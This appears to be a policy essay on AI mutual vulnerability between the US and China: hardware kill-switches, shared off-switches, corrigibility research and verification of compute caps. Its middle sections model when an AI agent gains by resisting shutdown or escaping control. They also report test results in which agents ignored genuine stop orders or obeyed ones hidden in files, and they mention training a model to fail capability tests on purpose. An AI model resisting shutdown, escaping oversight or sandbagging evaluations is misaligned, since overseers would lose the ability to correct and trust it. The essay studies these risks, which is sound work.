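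Buyers who have an alternative may reject the hook. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the police listen in with a warrant. Two government agencies would each have held half of the key to each chip, much as Frankel's centres would each have held part of a destruct code. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could block police access. The chip relied on a 16-bit check, which has only 65,536 possible values, and did not limit the number of attempts. Blaze's method took about 42 minutes on average to find a forgery that the chip would accept. Few people bought the chip when they could get encryption without a government key, and the administration gave up on it.

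China falls between these cases, since it can keep Nvidia out of government data centres but can't yet replace foreign chips everywhere. A hook would probably push Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry, so Washington would have strong leverage for perhaps a few years.

America's allies have begun to worry as well. Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks* records a House of Lords debate in January 2026 in which one speaker complained that British government departments could no longer credibly switch away from American suppliers, and argued that a state has no sovereignty if it can't inspect or leave the systems that shape its decisions. A rival would have this concern more strongly than an ally does.

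A hook held by the supplier is also one-sided. China sells few advanced AI chips to the United States, so it couldn't answer an American shutdown in kind. It does sell the United States a lot of electrical equipment, and in May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar power inverters. Mutual suspicion of this sort gives both governments a reason to replace each other's products, but it doesn't create hooks that both sides recognise and expect to last.

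### Giving the switch to a rival

The most direct way to create mutual vulnerability would be for the United States and China each to give the other a switch that shuts down its own largest AI training site. Either government could then stop the other's site without a missile strike or cyberattack, and could later switch it back on undamaged.

The exchange's stability depends partly on where each side keeps its trigger. Suppose Washington shuts down Horinger on Monday. If Beijing keeps its trigger on separate equipment, it can shut down New Carlisle on Tuesday, and Washington has gained one day's work. If Beijing's trigger runs on computers at Horinger, shutting down the site also prevents retaliation, which gives Washington a large advantage from striking first.

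New Carlisle is also about six times as large as Horinger, so Beijing might welcome a one-for-one shutdown. The two governments could instead put hooks on only a Horinger-sized part of New Carlisle, but then about five-sixths of the American site would keep running and the threat would hardly restrain Washington.

A reversible switch is also more tempting to use than a missile. A government might turn off the New Carlisle site for a weekend during a trade dispute, even if it would never bomb it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the shutdown would probably delay them by little more than a weekend. To deter a bid for dominance, the rival would need to be able to keep the site off for months, and the owner would spend those months trying to remove the hook or restart the work elsewhere.

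Criminals or a third country might also steal a switch. If someone broke into the Chinese control centre and shut down New Carlisle, Washington would have good reason to blame Beijing, and Beijing might not know about the theft. Frankel's precautions would help, particularly splitting the code and limiting the number of attempts, but he designed them for one government guarding its own codes. If the two countries exchanged switches, Washington would depend on how carefully Beijing guarded a code for an American data centre.

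Both governments would probably refuse to put hooks on military systems, and they would be right to, because a hook in the systems that control retaliation would bring back the danger Power described. Limiting the exchange to large training sites would preserve each side's ability to strike back, but those sites increasingly also do military work. An inspector would have trouble showing that a data centre was purely civilian, and the owner would have an incentive to move its most valuable work to sites without hooks.

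### Switches that need several hands

"Joint off-switch" can mean two nearly opposite things. If Washington and Beijing must both agree before New Carlisle stops, Washington can veto the shutdown, so Beijing gains no power over it. If both must agree each month before New Carlisle may continue, either government can stop it by doing nothing. Anyone assessing a proposal should therefore find out what happens when the parties disagree.

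With more than two parties, a rule can require some of them but not all. Suppose five governments each hold a key. Each has a 5% chance of losing its key to the same thief, and a 10% chance of being unreachable or unwilling when the others need it. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Keys needed for a shutdown | Chance that a thief can cause one | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
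|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys protects well against both dangers if governments decide independently, but they don't. If three of the five are allies, they can act as one party, and a government outside the alliance will see the arrangement as a switch held by its rivals. If the three are divided over a war, they may all refuse at once.

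Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, would apply this idea to the rules that chips follow. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check what the chip was doing and block anything the rules forbade. Changing the rules could require approval from several states. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if it detected tampering, including an owner's attempt to remove the hook.

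This would make the chips a better hostage than an exposed data centre. Beijing might gain by destroying New Carlisle even if Washington had kept its promises, but nobody in Beijing would decide whether to disable these chips. They would stop only if their owner broke a rule or opened the enclosure. The danger would instead come from mistakes in the rules and faults in the hardware. If a faulty sensor disabled thousands of chips during a crisis, Washington might not believe it was an accident. Governments would also have to trust the factory that made the processors, just as Allen and Levin's plan requires trust in the makers of missile electronics.

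In a looser arrangement, governments would keep their own switches and agree on when to use them. The campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes an international system modelled on the hotline between Moscow and Washington. It suggests regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for countries that don't take part. The drills would show that each government could stop its own systems, which is valuable if a dangerous AI spreads across borders, but not that it would do so while winning a race.

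Frankel suggested a similar arrangement for missiles, in which the superpowers could share the satellites that carried their destruct signals, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package. Sharing would save money and let both countries know that the system existed, without letting either use the other's codes. Rivals in AI could likewise share alarms and test signals while keeping their own codes secret.

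The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 research agenda proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development around the world. The institute wants governments to build it before they agree to use it, and then to halt the development of more capable systems together. Unlike MAIM, the plan relies on governments stopping projects on their own territory, so nobody would need to leave a data centre open to attack.

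An agreement of this kind would work best against a danger that both rivals fear, such as an AI system that neither can control. If China mainly fears that the United States will succeed in controlling a superintelligence, it needs a way to stop the project without American consent. The United States has the least reason to give China that ability when the project is close to succeeding.

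## Whether an AI system will accept shutdown when a rival could order it

Even if Washington gave Beijing a working shutdown switch for the New Carlisle data centre, the AI system running there might find a way round it. A missile cannot resist being disabled, but an AI agent, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, may be able to copy itself elsewhere, mislead its operators or alter the software that the switch depends on. Whether it would do so depends partly on how its developers trained it and partly on who can use the switch.

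### Why a goal can conflict with a switch

An agent usually can't finish its task once somebody has turned it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

A more patient agent would give up more to stay on. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a fixed reward at every step while it runs. If that reward is 1, the agent values each step 1% less than the one before, and its overseers have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, then staying under their control is worth about 50 to the agent. Escaping for good is worth 99 minus any penalty for escaping, so the agent escapes if the penalty is below about 49. An agent that valued each step half as much as the one before would lose by escaping even if there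 were no penalty.

In this model, escape is more attractive to the agent when a rival can also shut it down. If Beijing also had an independent 1% chance of stopping the agent at each step, the agent would value staying under control at only about 34 and would accept a loss of up to about 65 to escape both governments.

Saklakov assumes that an escape always succeeds and that the agent's goals don't include avoiding harm to people. If such an agent loses nothing by fighting, there is no stable peace, because overseers who foresee the fight will try to shut it down first.

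Real systems may not resemble this agent. Much of the theory rests on a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in many settings, most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the proof reveals little about how an agent with particular goals will behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, which could conflict with staying on.

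### What a corrigible system would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked more of a corrigible system than accepting correction and shutdown. They required it to:

- tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- avoid manipulating or deceiving them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break
- preserve their ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems.

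Meeting all four at once is hard. Suppose a system expects to gain 10 by finishing its work and 3 by shutting down on command. It then has a reason to prevent the command. If its designers raise the reward for shutting down to 12, it has a reason to provoke the command instead. Soares and colleagues studied ways of making the two outcomes equally valuable to the system, so that it would gain nothing by influencing whether the command is given.

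But an indifferent system also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) notes that some related designs behave as if they were certain nobody would shut them down, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond. No proposal that Soares and colleagues examined met every requirement, and their institute, MIRI, called the problem "wide-open" in its announcement, *New paper* (2014).

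Obeying a shutdown order may not be enough either. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any agents it has created have shut down. Beijing would care about the shutdown itself, since an American system could stop at New Carlisle while its copies kept running elsewhere.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tried to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

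Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad, they will allow it only if it is good, so deferring to them is worth 6 on average. The robot leaves its off switch working because the human's decision gives it information it didn't have.

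As an illustration that goes beyond their paper, suppose a rival can also force a shutdown, with probability q. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − q). If the robot can avoid both switches by acting immediately, doing so is better than deferring when q is above 2/3. Here q is the probability that the rival stops a good action. Whether the rival also stops bad actions doesn't change the result, because the human would have stopped those anyway.

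The more confident the robot is, the less interference it takes to tip the balance.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring with no rival | Acting at once is better if the rival's chance of stopping it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 75% | 5 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 11% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human's decision to turn a robot off with a lightning strike, which may also turn it off but carries no information about whether its plan was good. A shutdown that Beijing orders for its own advantage gives a robot serving Washington similarly little information. An off switch that rivals can use therefore weakens an AI system's reason to accept shutdown, especially if the system is usually right.

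Their general result makes the same point. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ²R − |μ|C.

Here R measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A rival who stops the robot at random lowers R, and also raises C if the robot's best guess is to act.

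The human's mistakes also affect whether an AI system will accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions.

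An agent may not accept shutdown even from a perfectly rational overseer if the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. Running old code on the new version does little harm, but running new code on the old version crashes the computer. With the example's payoffs, always asking the user is worth 1 on average, while running old code without asking and asking only about new code is worth 1.75.

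If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, asking every time would be worth 2, and it would have no reason to act without asking. A government may therefore weaken its control over its own AI system if it keeps secrets from the system or can't understand what the system knows. Both problems are more likely in a crisis with a rival.

### Thornley's theorems and the reply

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot is trying to serve the human. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider range of agents. First, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Second, agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Third, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button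 later. Developers want patient agents for long projects, but that patience can also make the agents hard to shut down.

Thorstad replies that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. For example, a dog may prefer to eat something it found on the pavement but drop it when its owner tells it to. A request to shut down also gives an agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would see a difference between ignoring a button and ignoring a request.

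Thornley's case must also assume that agents will be badly mistaken about what people want or largely indifferent to it. Thornley argues that developers may fail to train agents to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Thorstad's reply is more reassuring about whether a system will accept shutdown by its overseer than by a rival. American engineers who ask their system to stop have probably seen something wrong, whereas Beijing may ask only because it has seen the system succeeding. An agent that cares about what its owner wants therefore has much less reason to obey Beijing, unless its owner has told it to.

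### Training an agent not to care when it stops

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such an agent would choose at random between options that keep it running for different lengths of time, but would still choose the best of the options that keep it running equally long. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will never sacrifice anything to change when it shuts down.

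Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, but resisting makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

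An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting shutdown with allowing it separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both times, so it doesn't resist.

Under Thornley's proposal, developers could in principle make a system that resists sabotage but accepts shutdown. He defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so the agent can still protect itself from other harm, such as passing cars. Such a system at New Carlisle could defend itself against Beijing's hackers and still stop when the agreed signal arrived.

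If an AI system accepts shutdown, the outcome depends on who can send the signal. Guarding the shutdown code against theft makes an early shutdown less likely, so an agent that won't use resources to change when it is shut down wouldn't guard the code on its own behalf. Its owner would have to protect the code by other means.

Threatening to turn off such an agent wouldn't deter it either, because it ignores how its actions affect when it is shut down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. It steals, even though stealing makes an early shutdown almost certain and will probably cost its user a further $100. Thornley accepts this recklessness as a drawback but answers that the owner can turn the agent off and retrain it not to steal. But a military agent might provoke Beijing just as recklessly. Mutual vulnerability works by making someone fear losing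 the system, and here only the owner could have that fear.

The training method has had some early success. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) reports that agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in unfamiliar settings.

Thorstad objects that this training method reduces performance. In a simple game where an agent can press a button for more time to collect coins, an agent trained this way will still choose the shorter game about half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins collected. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and doubts that developers should accept it before they know how serious shutdown resistance is.

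Another design, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), treats the shutdown order as part of the human's message to an assisting system and requires that blocking the order never be the system's best choice. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes giving a system the goal of being turned off, so that if it ever escaped control, it would shut down instead of harming people.

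Soares and colleagues had warned that a system whose goal is to be shut down might manipulate people into turning it off. The proposal argues that this problem is not so serious, but a rival's ability to shut the system down could make it worse. If the owner refused to turn the system off, it could behave threateningly until Beijing did.

### Whose order counts

In the newest tests, from October 2026, AI agents usually stopped when told to, but none of the seven models complied in every scenario (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026, *ShutdownMod*). To examine impersonation, the researchers also gave agents genuine stop orders as plain text, with no way to check the sender, and separately hid stop orders in files and other data that the agents read while working. An agent should obey the genuine orders and ignore the hidden ones.

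| Model | Failed to obey a genuine order | Obeyed a hidden order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48% | 0 of 32 |

The models that were hardest to fool also tended to be the hardest to stop. A rival who could slip text into an agent's working files might have stopped Gemini without using an official shutdown mechanism.

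Agents generally obeyed genuine shutdown orders much more often when they could check a digital signature. On the same set of tasks, Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to zero and Qwen's from 48% to 12%, although DeepSeek's rose slightly. But some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still kept working. In sessions based on real programmers' work, 61% of the failures to stop came after a successful check.

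How much proof an agent should demand before obeying a shutdown order depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order does 100 units of harm and obeying a forged one does 1. The agent should stop even if it thinks the order has only a 1% chance of being genuine. If the agent is defending a power grid in wartime and obeying a forged order would also do 100 units of harm, it should stop only if the order is more likely genuine than not.

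A signature on a shutdown order can't show whether the signer was free to refuse. If a gunman forces an engineer to sign, the owner would want the system to ignore the order. If Beijing threatens to bomb New Carlisle and the president orders a shutdown to avoid war, the system should obey, even though the president is also acting under a threat. Deterrence depends on leaders being able to give way, and a system that refused every order given under foreign pressure would prevent them from doing so.

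Letting the system decide which kind of pressure it was facing would be dangerous, because an agent that wanted to keep running could always conclude that its owner had been coerced. Splitting the shutdown code between several places, as Frankel proposed for missiles, would at least keep a gunman from forcing a shutdown through one engineer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, addresses part of this problem. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down, though Claude may object openly. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. If the training held, a thief could shut down a stolen copy but could not put it to use.

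Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

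Both companies wrote their rules for systems that answer to a developer and its customers. A government that gave a foreign rival a shutdown switch would have to add that rival to the parties the system answers to, and specify what the system should do when the government and the rival disagree.

### A duty to an overseer and exposure to an enemy

Supporters of the ABM Treaty and supporters of corrigibility both want to leave a powerful system open to interference, but by different people and for different reasons.

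| | Exposed cities in the missile era | A corrigible AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can interfere? | An enemy | An overseer entitled to give orders |
| Why allow it? | To make each government afraid to attack | To let people correct the system's mistakes |
| Must both sides be exposed? | Yes | No |
| What happens if someone uses it? | Millions of people die | The system stops, usually at little cost |
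| What would end it? | An effective defence | A system that resists its overseer |

Donald Brennan objected that assured destruction left citizens at an enemy's mercy. His objection mostly does not apply to corrigibility, because an overseer who can shut a system down normally wants it to succeed. It does apply if the government gives a rival control of the shutdown switch. A switch inside American computers would then closely resemble the mines Brennan imagined under American cities, although using it would kill far fewer people.

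A single switch could still serve both purposes when the two governments fear the same thing. In the earlier example, where the action may be worth 10 or −10, deferring is worth 4 instead of 6 if the American overseer misses half the bad actions. If Beijing could also stop the system, and caught half of the bad actions the Americans missed, deferring would be worth 5. Beijing's switch would remain useful to Washington as long as Beijing blocked fewer than one in six good actions.

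Beijing might stay below that limit if it used the switch only on systems that had escaped control. But in a race, it would have a reason to block good actions, because those would put Washington ahead.

Beijing could send a shutdown demand to Washington, which would then give the order, so the system would need to obey only its usual overseer. A corrigible system would make Washington's promise to stop more believable. But Beijing would depend on Washington to keep that promise when the temptation to break it was strongest.

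Corrigibility would make it harder for Beijing to keep a shutdown switch that worked without American consent. A corrigible system lets its programmers alter it, and they might alter it to ignore Beijing. To prevent this, the system would have to resist its own programmers, which is the behavior Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out. This is another reason to build a lasting foreign switch into hardware rather than rely on the system's training.

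Corrigibility also eases only one of the fears behind MAIM, the fear of a system nobody controls. The fear of American dominance might grow, because a system that obeyed Washington would be a better weapon. Beijing could reasonably welcome American research on corrigibility and still want a way to sabotage the resulting systems.

### Whether competition rewards systems that are hard to stop

Thornley points out that if agents that are easy to shut down are not very useful, some developers may choose to make useful agents that are not easy to shut down. Deferring to people can make even an agent that works well less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more willing to wait for approval can reduce the value it produces, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

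Delay adds to the pressure to act without human approval, because value lost while waiting for a person affects the calculation in the same way as value lost to a rival's interference. In the 60% example, acting at once becomes better when the delay destroys more than two-thirds of the action's value. At 90% confidence, a loss of just over 11% is enough. A cyber defence agent that waits ten minutes for approval may lose far more than that, so a government that fears falling behind has a reason to stop requiring approval.

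Ordinary customers, however, give developers a reason to build agents that accept shutdown, since few companies would buy an agent that kept deleting files after someone told it to stop. The evidence so far gives this view some support. In each of three sets of tests by Biyani and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of cases when signature checks were available. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, Chinese models that anyone can download, had the highest failure rates. So the strongest commercial pressure has not obviously produced the systems that most often fail to stop. But the tests covered only programming tasks and could not detect an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order to stop.

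Competition between governments may reward agents that resist a rival's shutdown orders. A company's customers want to be able to stop their own agents. A defence ministry wants that too, but it also wants agents that no foreigner can stop. It could ask developers to train models to obey a short list of officials and treat every other stop order as an attack. Beijing might then see a sensible precaution against forged orders as hardening against its own, particularly if an earlier agreement had left it with a way to shut the models down. It would also struggle to find out what the training had done. Saklakov cites results suggesting that checking an advanced agent's incentives is intractable in general.

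Rivals can still share some of this research safely. In *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, set priorities for AI safety research. They compare some safety work to the information that Boeing and Airbus share about aviation accidents, because sharing it gives neither side much advantage and an accident would harm both. They include risk evaluations and some verification methods in this group. The United States and China could exchange tests of whether a system stops for its own overseer. But each would have good reason to keep secret which forged messages still fooled its models, because the other could use those messages to shut them down.

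## Capability caps and how rivals would check them

Rivals that exchange safety tests can still build stronger systems, but under a capability cap they would agree not to build some of them. Each government would give up a chance to escape its existing vulnerability, though neither could use the cap to harm the other. A government far ahead in AI might build defences that its rival couldn't penetrate, or weapons that could destroy the rival's means of retaliation. The ABM Treaty closed off one such escape by limiting missile defences. A cap would be meant to close off others before anyone knew exactly what they were.

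A cap is also less dangerous in a crisis than an exposed data centre or a shared off-switch, because neither side holds a weapon that it must use or lose. But one side might keep to the limit after the other has stopped, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to break the cap too. That reason is stronger if cheating could put the rival ahead quickly and go unnoticed for a long time.

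### Three things a cap could limit

The simplest cap limits training computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer is using, and for how long, can estimate this number during training. The European Union's AI Act already uses a computation threshold to presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. But a developer can stay under a limit and still produce a more capable model by finding better algorithms, training on a stronger model's answers, or having the finished model use more computation on each question.

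A cap on tested abilities more directly limits what rivals fear. It might forbid any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. However, testers can test a model only after it is trained, and by then a spy could steal it or its owner could use it in secret. A developer might also train a model to fail the test on purpose and restore the ability later.

The two governments could instead limit how far AI systems do the research needed to build their successors. This would directly restrict the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter. Such research is also the hardest of the three to observe, since it happens inside a company and developers hand it over to AI gradually. A practical agreement might use the amount of computation a project uses to decide which projects to examine, then test those models and interview the people who built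 them.

### Why a low limit can make a first strike easier

Limiting weapons can make an attack more attractive, as Schelling showed with an example. Suppose the United States can retaliate effectively only if at least 100 of its missiles survive a Soviet attack, and each Soviet missile has an even chance of destroying an American one.

| American missiles | Share the Soviets must destroy | Soviet missiles needed |
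|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over half | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Just over three-quarters | More than 800 |
| 800 | Just over seven-eighths | More than 2,400 |

If the Soviets fire one shot at each American missile, they destroy about half of them. Two shots at each destroy about three-quarters, and three destroy about seven-eighths. The larger the American force, the more shots the Soviets need per American missile to reduce the force to a given number of survivors.

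If a treaty allows each side 200 missiles, a Soviet attack with the whole force leaves the United States with about 100, and a handful of hidden missiles would be enough to give the Soviets the advantage. They would have to hide more than 400 extra missiles if the limit were 400, and more than 1,600 if it were 800. A treaty with deeper cuts can therefore need much better inspections.

Low caps on AI also make a small hidden stock of chips more valuable. Suppose Beijing secretly keeps 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Beijing's hidden total would be about an eighth of what Washington may legally use on a single model if the cap is 10²⁷ operations, but more than 100 times as much if the cap is 10²⁴.

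But a model trained with 100 times the permitted computation wouldn't necessarily give Beijing a decisive lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, so Beijing's hidden chips might only reproduce an existing model. Washington could also restart its own training once it discovered the breach, whereas a country whose missiles have been destroyed can't rebuild them before the war ends. A low cap is most dangerous if the agreement also requires governments to dismantle their chips, or if a small lead in AI quickly produces a larger one.

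### Working out breakout time

Training takes up part of breakout time, the time a cheat needs to gain a decisive lead:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 289 days on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and about 29 days on a million such chips. The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast, and 100,000 of them would need about 129 days.

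The same cap would give Washington a much shorter breakout time than Beijing, unless it also limited the number of chips. If the two sites that began this comparison both used H100s, and each chip with its supporting equipment drew 1.3 kilowatts, New Carlisle would hold about 800,000 chips and Horinger about 130,000. New Carlisle could finish the run in about 36 days and Horinger in about 220. If Washington cheated, and Beijing noticed on day 20 and began its own run at once, Washington would finish about 200 days before Beijing.

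A rival that breaks the cap also needs time before training to gather chips and data, and time afterwards to turn the model into weapons, defences or faster research. The last step could take years if Mazarr is right that military power changes slowly, or much less if the model can improve itself.

Inspectors therefore have to detect a forbidden run early enough for the other government to respond before it finishes. Suppose inspectors need 60 days to notice the run, and the other government needs another 90 to decide what to do and carry it out. A run on 100,000 chips would be about half finished after those 150 days, while a run on a million chips would have ended four months earlier.

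### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap on computation allows the equivalent of nine times as much computation after two years. By then, the cheat's 289-day run would take 32 days on the same chips.

Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with the true figure probably between five and 14 months. Later work from Epoch AI, based on benchmark scores, found faster progress, but broadly consistent with that estimate.

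| Required computation halves every | Gain each year | What a fixed cap permits after two years | Length of the equivalent 289-day run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times as much | 88 days |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times as much | 36 days |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times as much | 10 days |

The middle estimate is close to the assumed rate, but the range is so wide that a government couldn't know whether its cap would still be a meaningful limit in two years. More chips would shorten breakout time further. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's total AI computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a cheat's computing power grew at that rate and algorithms improved at the middle rate, the 289-day run would take about a month if it started a year from now and three to four days if it started in two years.

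A low cap might lose its effect more slowly than a high one. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported in November 2025 that many improvements since 2012 helped large models much more than small ones, so progress at small scales had been far slower than usually estimated. A cap would also prevent some of the large experiments that developers use to find better methods.

The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate for better algorithms. If they cut it by a factor of three a year and algorithms improved 5.3-fold a year, developers could still do about three times as much after two years. If algorithms improved only 1.8-fold a year, developers could do only about a third as much after two years, and they would complain that the cap was blocking harmless work. Each government would also have a reason to keep its best algorithms secret, because they would be more valuable when computation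 was scarce.

### Counting chips and measuring power

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if each could use a large state's resources to cheat. They advise tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. A country that cheats might not need a large building, since developers are getting better at linking distant sites into one training run.

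Each government would begin by declaring its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They could check a random sample instead of examining every chip. If 1% of the declared chips at a site were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal this about 95% of the time. Inspectors could also compare the total with factory and sales records. Signs of cheating would include a missing chip, a serial number that appeared twice, or factory records showing that more chips had been made than declared.

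Counting chips misses any that were never recorded. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, which suggests how much a count could miss. A state that makes its own chips could also hide a production line.

Chips could instead report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. This method reveals less about the site than a visit would, but someone who extracted the key could use it in another device to make the chip seem to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need stronger protection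 before governments can rely on this method.

Power use provides a separate check. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁷ operations uses about 900 gigawatt-hours of electricity, however many chips share the work. A site whose owner has declared it idle shouldn't draw 100 megawatts, and satellites may detect the heat if it does. But a run of 10²⁴ operations uses only a thousandth as much electricity, an amount New Carlisle draws in less than an hour. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are also too rough to reveal such a small difference.

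Even an exact meter shows only how hard the chips are working. Training a new model and answering customers' questions can both use a lot of power. The pattern of power use over time might distinguish them, but a determined cheat could disguise that pattern by running useless calculations. Scher and Thiergart think the method could work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so they could learn what each kind of work looks like on a meter.

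### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can also ask the owner of a data centre to account for its chips' time by keeping a register of every job. The inspectors then rerun parts of some jobs on other computers and compare the results. If the results differ, the owner may have invented the declared job to hide something else.

The aim is to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed above, the share of those hours that inspectors must account for depends heavily on the cap.

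| Cap on one training run | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's year that inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 694 million | 21% |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 92% |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 99.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.7 million | 99.9% |

Low caps on AI are harder to enforce than high ones because inspectors have to close much smaller gaps in their accounting, a problem Schelling identified with low missile limits. Inspectors also have to assess all of an owner's sites together. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, they could account for 95% of the computing time at each of ten sites and find no breach, but the owner could reach six times the cap by combining the unexplained 5% from all ten.

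Rerunning a job could reveal trade secrets, so both sides would have to trust the data centre that did it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model, which can amount to terabytes at a time for a very large model. When the model answers a question, it sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers, but using them together for a large training run would be very inefficient.

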